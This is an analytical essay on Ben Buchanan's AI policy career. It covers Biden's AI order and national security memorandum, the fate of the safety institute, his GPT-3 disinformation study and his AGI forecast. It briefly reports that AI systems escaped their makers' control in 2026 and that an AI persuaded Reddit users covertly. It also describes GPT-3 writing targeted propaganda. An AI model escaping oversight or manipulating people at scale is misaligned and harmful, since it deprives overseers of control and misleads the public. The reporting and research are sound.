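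Buchanan had thought that companies paid AI specialists too well for the government to compete, but in June 2024 he said that agencies had hired hundreds of them and were turning good people away. The government put all its AI vacancies on one website, which he called a "herculean" feat given how many agencies were involved, and the Department of Homeland Security set up an AI corps of about 50. He later said that the government had probably hired more than a thousand specialists in 2023 and 2024. By late 2025 he feared that it was losing these gains, and he cited the firing of Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's chief AI officer.

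### The National Security Memorandum

The executive order also called for a separate memorandum on defence and intelligence. Buchanan told interviewers to expect it at the end of July 2024. That was only the deadline for officials to send the president a draft, and Biden signed the memorandum on 24 October.

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) binds government agencies, not companies. It starts from the fact, which Buchanan brings up in almost every interview, that the government did not pay for the development of the current kind of AI and has little control over what companies release. The government did pay for the early development of nuclear weapons, spacecraft, radar and the internet, so its officials understood those technologies and could steer them. The AI that defence officials had used for decades was built for single tasks. The memorandum directed them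 to prepare for general-purpose models and to redesign their organisations around these models.

Buchanan worried that America would be slow to adopt AI. He told ChinaTalk that Britain and France invented the tank in the First World War without working out how to use it, and that Germany had worked it out in time for the Second. He was "deathly afraid" that America would invent advanced AI and another country would learn to fight with it first. He wanted someone to do for AI what Admiral Hyman Rickover had done for nuclear power in the navy, and wanted new models in classified use soon after their release.

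A framework that the administration issued with the memorandum prohibited agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, and from removing humans from decisions about launching nuclear weapons. For uses that the administration allowed but considered risky, agencies had to follow safeguards such as testing and human oversight.

The memorandum also made the AI Safety Institute the government's main point of contact for companies that wanted a model tested before or after release. The institute would test for risks from hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and systems acting on their own, while the Energy Department handled nuclear risks. Testing was voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already signed agreements with the institute. Kelly ran the institute, which had hired Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training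 AI on human feedback. Buchanan said that engineers at the companies welcomed the help, because few of them knew much about biology and the government had long studied biological threats.

### Whether the measures were sound

The 10^26 threshold is based on the computing power used to train a model, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the model is. Better algorithms and distillation both let developers get similar ability from less computing power. DeepSeek's V3, the strong model behind the company's reasoning system of early 2025, took an estimated 3 × 10^24 operations to train, about a thirtieth of the threshold. That estimate uses the standard figure of six operations per parameter per fragment of text, with 37 billion parameters used for each fragment and 14.8 trillion fragments in training. Biden's officials saw part of the problem, since they set a threshold a thousand times lower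 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

In his 2024 interviews, Buchanan defended the reporting duty but said little about the computing threshold. He came closest to addressing it that spring, when he told The Cipher Brief that computing power decided only which developers had to report on the most powerful general systems, while the ordinary regulators dealt with harmful uses of any system. He admitted that this was not "neat one-stop shopping for regulation" and thought it should not be. The threshold was a reasonable way to decide whom to question first, because in 2023 new abilities were most likely to appear in the largest training runs. It would have needed regular revision, and it could never have covered a small model made by copying a large one.

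Republicans had a broader complaint. Their 2024 platform promised to repeal the order, and a fact sheet from Trump's White House, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful". Their legal objection is that Congress passed the Defense Production Act to mobilise industry for war, and that using it to collect test results on commercial software stretches the law. Buchanan himself called it a "wartime authority". He said the administration was using "the full extent of executive authorities", but he told the Washington AI Network that the government could not require watermarks or make companies publish what data they had trained on. Trump revoked the order before any court had ruled on it.

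Buchanan answered the charge that the order burdened innovation by telling CSIS that the administration had used a "light touch" and that "you can go faster when you go safer". As an example, he said that early railways had many accidents until companies and the government agreed on safety standards, after which trains ran faster and more safely.

American railways adopted air brakes and automatic couplers on all their trains because Congress required it in 1893, so the example counts against Buchanan's description of such standards as "usually non-regulatory". His own order also regulated companies by compelling them to report. He has a stronger case that the burden was small, because the reporting duty applied to a handful of very rich companies, several of which had already promised to do the tests.

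The strongest objection has proved to be that executive action does not last, and Buchanan largely conceded it in advance. The day after signing the order, Biden met four leading senators in the Oval Office to ask for legislation. Buchanan was there and found the meeting unusually bipartisan. By the following June Congress had passed very little, and Buchanan said that "at some point we are going to need Congress". He still told CSIS in December 2024, after Trump's election, that he expected "far more continuity than not". He saw nothing partisan about building data centres at home, competing with China or letting companies volunteer for tests.

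### What survived

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty. Days later he told officials to end Biden's measures to regulate advanced models, according to Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026). That March, in Klein's interview *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* (2025), Buchanan defended the record, saying "we were building a foundation" for something that would arrive after Biden had left. His reply does not settle whether the foundation was large enough for the AI he expected.

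The memorandum stayed in force longer, until 5 June 2026, when Trump replaced it with a directive known as NSPM-11. Buchanan had said in late 2025 that he did not know the memorandum's status. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the replacement as a change from putting careful governance first to putting speed of adoption first. Klare sees the same directive, along with an executive order from three days earlier, as a turn towards caution. The two readings are compatible because *Speed Over Caution* compares NSPM-11 with Biden's memorandum, while Klare compares it with Trump's own first year.

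Faster adoption, which Buchanan wanted, therefore remains the policy even though his memorandum is no longer in force, but the limits on adoption are weaker. Trump's White House says systems in the field must be "robust, steerable, controllable". The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), says the directive only "pays lip service" to civil liberties. The directive also has a rule, new since Biden, that no company may disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

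Buchanan was right to expect continuity, at least on voluntary testing. The Trump administration kept the AI Safety Institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and then, in autumn 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred term for AI. The institute still does the job Buchanan described. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reported that the three companies agreed in May 2026 to share early versions of their models with it.

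The institute is in poor shape, though. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and nobody has taken the post permanently since. The institute has also stopped publishing its findings on the safety of particular systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

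The institute's officials now report informally to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported a plan to move three senior staff there, under the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Critics fear that political appointees will soften or bury unwelcome results. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the institute more money and attention. Both could happen, but outsiders can't find out whether anyone has interfered with an institute that publishes nothing. Under Biden, the institute was also part of the executive branch, and no law protected its independence then either.

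Trump's officials have returned to the voluntary approach that Biden used in July 2023. In August 2026 the leading companies agreed to voluntary government review of their most advanced models, but the administration kept the text of the agreement private, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. Advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it. Biden's commitments were public, though equally unenforceable.

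On 29 September, after reports that AI systems had escaped their makers' control, Trump signed a further accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies promised internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight, and Trump spoke of "tremendous self-policing". The 2023 promises were mainly about testing models before release, whereas this accord is about how each company checks itself. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January.

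By November the administration had not said how it would monitor any of this. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration is considering whether to give the accord legal force. In June, a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft bill of more than 250 pages. According to the accounting firm EY, the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to undergo outside audits and report incidents, and it would protect whistleblowers. A later president could not revoke such a law alone, the way Trump revoked Biden's order.

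## His forecast of AGI and the bargain he proposes between government and AI companies

Buchanan wanted the government to prepare early because he expected AI to become far more capable within a few years. He told ChinaTalk that when he began exploring AI in 2014 and 2015, he found it intriguing but did not yet know where it was heading. He was then working on hacking, which he calls "cops and robbers on the internet", and AI seemed to raise bigger questions about what intelligence is. The scaling laws convinced him between 2018 and 2020, and GPT-3, released in May 2020, gave him more evidence that spending heavily on training produced much better models.

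### His test of GPT-3

Buchanan's last academic project before he joined the White House tested whether GPT-3 could write disinformation. OpenAI gave him and three CSET colleagues free access to the model before the public could use it, and they published their results in CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* in 2021.

They gave GPT-3 six tasks that are common in disinformation campaigns. It was best at writing many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial, and needed little human help. It could also expand a headline into a story. It easily imitated the cryptic posts of the QAnon conspiracy theory, though the team could not tell how believers would respond. With a person guiding it, it produced messages aimed at particular racial or religious groups within minutes, and some contained stereotypes and racist language.

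For the fifth task, the team had GPT-3 rewrite five Associated Press (AP) articles with a political slant. In one original headline, the AP said that President Trump had not asked his supporters to disperse after they stormed the Capitol. GPT-3 changed it to "President Trump is Rightfully Disappointed", according to Infosecurity Magazine (2021). The rewritten articles scored lower for authenticity than the originals.

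For the last task, persuasion, GPT-3 wrote short statements for and against withdrawing American troops from Afghanistan and imposing sanctions on China, and team members chose which ones to use. *Disinformation at Scale*, by two of Buchanan's co-authors, Lohn and Musser (2021), includes an example that describes sanctions as "senseless self-harm" that would make China less cooperative on climate change.

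The researchers showed the statements to a sample of Americans and surveyed their opinions. After people read five messages against sanctions, the share who opposed sanctions doubled. Dunhill (2021), in *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input*, reports that 1,171 people took part and found the statements at least somewhat convincing 63 per cent of the time, or 70 per cent when the statements matched their own views. In one case, reading the statements made people 54 per cent more likely to agree with the position GPT-3 had argued for. Infosecurity Magazine puts the sample at about 1,700 people.

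These are relative changes, which can sound larger than they are. If opposition to sanctions had doubled from 10 per cent to 20, four in five people would still not have opposed them. A survey taken just after people read something also cannot show whether their new opinion lasts. A later experiment, Stanford HAI's *How Persuasive is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024), gives the result some support. It compares six articles from covert foreign campaigns with articles GPT-3 wrote on the same topics. Americans found GPT-3's articles nearly as persuasive.

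Buchanan thought the main danger was scale, because a campaign could try many versions of a message "and see what sticks", as he put it in Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021). Lohn and Musser estimated the cost of writing 1 per cent of the posts on a network that carries 850 million a day, or 8.5 million posts daily. GPT-3 needed about 1.5 seconds for each, so the campaign would have to run about 150 copies of the model around the clock. At $50 an hour per copy, that would cost about $65 million a year.

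A government could afford this, but it would also need about 350,000 fake accounts if each posted once an hour. Buchanan and his colleagues therefore advised platforms to look for fake accounts rather than try to recognise machine-written text. He also expected someone to eventually release an open version of GPT-3, which would make the technology much harder to control. Anyone can now download open models far better than GPT-3.

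In April 2026 Buchanan told ChinaTalk that AI had become much more persuasive since his test. He cited an experiment from 2024 and 2025 in which researchers had an AI system post on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and award points to anyone who changes it. As he remembered it, the system scored in the top 1 per cent. People who post opinions there have asked to hear the other side, so they may be easier to persuade than most voters, but the system was competing with people who choose to argue on the forum.

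### The forecast of March 2025

Buchanan made his best-known forecast in March 2025, six weeks after he left the White House, in an interview with Ezra Klein for the *New York Times*. He expected extraordinarily capable AI systems in the next couple of years, quite likely during Trump's term, which ends on 20 January 2029.

He said he did not love the term AGI and was not sure anyone would quite build it within four years, but he expected something like it that would do a very wide range of work, some of it better than people. He based this on the trend in AI capabilities, which he had watched from the White House with no company's product to promote.

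This forecast is weaker than the interview's title, *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, suggests. It is also hard to disprove, because "something like" AGI has no exact threshold.

Klein accepted the forecast but thought Biden's policies were far too small for it, asking, "Is this policy debate about anything?" Buchanan's team had believed that perhaps the most transformative technology in history was two or three years away. Yet it required AI companies only to share safety data, and everything else it asked of them was voluntary.

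Buchanan replied that policymakers needed "intellectual humility". He thought they could see from the trend that powerful AI was coming soon, even without a "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. His team had restricted chip exports to gain time because it was confident that this would help whatever happened. It had also set up bodies such as the AI Safety Institute so that the next administration could decide how much to regulate.

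His reply is a good defence of not writing detailed rules in 2023, but it does not explain why the foundation was so weak. Officials could have seen, without knowing what AI would look like in 2027, that the institute needed more money and a basis in law, and that the next president could cancel the reporting duty with a signature. Congress deserves much of the blame, since only it could have provided the money and the law.

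The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejected the forecast in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, saying there was "almost zero chance" of AGI within two to three years. He argued that AI systems could not reliably apply what they had learned to unfamiliar cases, reason about abstractions, or keep track of facts without making some up. He had listed the same weaknesses in a 2001 book. He cited a recent reasoning model that often failed to multiply 20-digit numbers. He expected researchers to solve some of these problems in the next few years, but not all of them at once.

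Marcus welcomed Buchanan's remark about humility as an expression of doubt about when AGI would arrive. Klein then emailed Marcus to suggest that Buchanan had meant he was uncertain about what to do. Klein is probably right, since he had just asked Buchanan about policy.

By late 2026 neither deadline had passed, but "almost zero" already looked much too low. Buchanan had told ChinaTalk a year earlier that AI progress was, if anything, accelerating. His example was AlphaEvolve, a Google system that he said had found a way to multiply matrices 23 per cent better than anyone had in 50 years. He had conflated two results. AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying certain small matrices that needs one multiplication fewer than the old one. Separately, it made one of the routines Google uses to train its models 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by about 1 per cent. AI was still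 helping to build better AI, as he said, but the gain was much smaller than his figure implies.

Later evidence is stronger. Anthropic found Mythos's hacking ability hard to measure because the model got nearly full marks on every test. Claude's security proofs for 123 software libraries, which followed in October 2026, bear directly on Marcus's claim that AI cannot reason reliably about abstractions. A proof checker rejects any step that does not follow from the previous steps. But the checker also catches the model's mistakes, so the proofs are weaker evidence about work that no machine can check.

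### What government and companies would exchange

In autumn 2025 Buchanan proposed a bargain more ambitious than the Biden measures. Buchanan and Collins (2025) argue in *The AI Grand Bargain*, a Foreign Affairs essay, that American AI companies have grown very well on private money but now need help that only the government can give. Tantum (Teddy) Collins had belonged to the small White House group that pushed for the chip controls. Under the bargain, the government would help companies get electricity, foreign talent and protection from spies, and the companies would help the security agencies understand and use AI. The two sides would also work out how to weigh the technology's benefits against its risks.

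Electricity is the most urgent need. Anthropic estimated that American AI would require 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses. Data centres might then consume up to 12 per cent of the country's electricity. The United States added almost no net power between 2005 and 2020, but it added more than 100 gigawatts after Biden took office and signed a law subsidising clean energy. Buchanan and Collins want companies to pay for the new plants and the government to speed up permits and grid connections. If the government does not, they fear that companies will train their best models in places such as the Gulf, where an unhappy host government could cut the power.

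China already produces more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and in some months it has installed over 90 gigawatts of clean capacity. Buchanan and Collins point out that 90 gigawatts is almost double what American AI companies will need. The comparison exaggerates China's advantage, because capacity is a plant's maximum output and data centres need power day and night. Solar panels average perhaps a fifth of their capacity over a year, so 90 gigawatts of them would supply about 18 gigawatts on average. Even so, China could match the whole American requirement in a few such months.

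Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he had expected Trump to do much better on energy, since Republicans usually like to build. Trump signed an order to speed up permits for data centres, but he also cancelled solar projects, and his main budget law, passed in July 2025, cut support for power lines and clean energy. The 50-gigawatt estimate comes from a company that wants cheap power, and the essay discloses that Buchanan advises it. His complaint about Trump does not depend on the exact number.

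Buchanan and Collins are harsher about immigration policy. They cite a Georgetown study that found 70 per cent of the top AI researchers in the United States came from abroad. Immigrants also helped found 65 per cent of the country's leading AI companies. During his 2024 campaign Trump said foreign graduates of American colleges should get green cards automatically. In office he announced a $100,000 fee on applications for H-1B visas, the type most skilled workers use. An association of international educators expected foreign enrolment at American universities to fall by 30 to 40 per cent in 2025. Buchanan and Collins warn that some of the lost students will go to China instead.

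The essay's third kind of government help is protection from foreign spies. Spies have most reason to steal a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, because a thief then avoids the cost of training. Algorithmic techniques that save computing power are also valuable to China, which is short of chips. Buchanan and Collins want the government to warn companies about hacking attempts, advise them on security and help them vet foreign staff. Vetting could conflict with their call for more immigration. If officials vet people slowly or treat every Chinese applicant as a suspect, companies will lose many of the researchers that the visas were meant to attract.

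### Getting AI into the security agencies

The companies' main contribution would be to help the armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for hacking, logistics, weapons design and the analysis of intercepted messages and satellite pictures. Buchanan thinks the United States could build the best models, and even spread them around the world, and still fall behind China in national security, as Britain and France fell behind Germany after inventing the tank.

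The tank is a useful comparison. In 1940 France had about as many tanks as Germany, and many French tanks were better armoured, but Germany had worked out how to use its tanks with radios and aircraft. A lead in chips could likewise do little for an army that has not changed how it works. The comparison is less apt in another way, because an army could train with the same tank for years, whereas AI companies replace their models every few months.

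For almost all his time in the White House, Buchanan could not use the new AI models on government computers, even for unclassified work. ChinaTalk's Jordan Schneider doubted that agencies would reorganise themselves, because no competitor can put them out of business. Buchanan answered that fear of being outcompeted by another country should push them, though he accepted that they had to move more slowly than a start-up when lives were at stake. He also thinks the intelligence agencies need a change as large as the one early in the Cold War, when the United States created new agencies for spying from space.

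This answer is not very reassuring, because French generals had good reason to fear Germany and still learned the lesson only after France's defeat.

### The risks he worries about

Buchanan told ChinaTalk that a core job of government is to manage unlikely but extreme dangers that "affect everyone" and that others may have no reason to deal with. For AI, he names bioterrorism and hacking. In the essay, he and Collins add accidents in which an AI system does something its makers did not intend, mass unemployment, biased systems in health care, and the concentration of economic power. They attribute the fears of a deadly new pathogen and catastrophic accidents to other people, and do not say how likely they think either is.

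Buchanan opposes any government attempt to tell companies what political views their models should express, except where national security is involved. He worries that AI will damage people's relationships, but says he has no developed view on AI companions.

Buchanan thinks safety rules can help adoption because people are more willing to use a technology they trust. He and Collins call the limits in Biden's memorandum, such as those on surveillance and human rights abuses, essential to winning the trust of AI developers and the public. Engineers may refuse to do work that they fear will help the government spy on citizens. Buchanan also argues that rules can take little work to follow, citing an unnamed chief executive's estimate that the reporting duty in Biden's order took one employee about a day a year.

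Mythos led Buchanan to expect a similar advance in biology. Because it was a general-purpose model, he took its success at hacking as a sign that AI was getting better at everything. Anthropic had also reported that Mythos was very good at biology. Buchanan said that "at some point we will have a Mythos moment for bio", though he admitted he did not know enough biology to describe it. He thought it was fortunate that the advance in hacking had come first, because governments could learn from it.

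This is a reasonable warning, but success at hacking does not carry over directly to making pathogens. A model can try an attack on a piece of software thousands of times a day and see at once whether it works. Someone making a pathogen needs materials, a laboratory and practical skill, and each experiment may take weeks. But defence is also slower, because a new vaccine takes months at best, while a company can send a software patch to millions of computers overnight.

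Buchanan and Collins wrote that if AI ever let a single user cause a catastrophe, the government would have to consider sweeping rules on developing and using advanced systems, "even if that slows innovation". They did not say what the rules should be or how officials would recognise the danger in time.

### Whether companies would capture their overseers

The bargain could leave the government too dependent on AI companies to regulate them. Officials would learn much of what they know about AI from the companies they oversee, and the armed forces would rely on those companies' products. To guard against this, Buchanan and Collins mainly want the government to have its own technical experts, backed by a stronger testing institute. But they report that many of the experts hired under Biden have left or lost their jobs.

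In late 2025 Buchanan told ChinaTalk that lobbying is partly legitimate and partly a "corrosion of national security interests". He was fairly optimistic about resisting it, because the chip controls had stayed in place despite Nvidia's opposition and lobbying had not overcome a growing bipartisan agreement. But in the essay, he and Collins wrote that Trump had started dismantling that agreement "after heavy lobbying by industry". Trump's approval of H200 sales that December supports the essay's account more than Buchanan's optimism in the interview. If lobbying could weaken the policy he was most sure of, it could also weaken safety rules for companies that the armed forces depend on.

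The essay models the bargain on the railways. Buchanan and Collins recall that private companies planned and built most of the lines, while the government arranged permits and set safety rules. But the history of the railways also offers another warning. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who became attorney general the next year, advised a railway president not to try to abolish the new federal commission that oversaw the industry. He reasoned that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while hardly supervising anything.

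The government can also pressure the companies. By April 2026, as Schneider noted, the Trump White House was fighting with Anthropic, and in June Trump forbade companies to disable AI systems that the armed forces depend on. Buchanan and Collins expect both sides to renegotiate the bargain constantly, which would favour the side that needed the other less at the time.

Buchanan and Dean Ball have since called for outside audits, which could help because officials would no longer have to rely on the companies' own accounts of their models. That would work only if the auditors were independent, but under the accord Trump signed in September 2026, the companies hire them.
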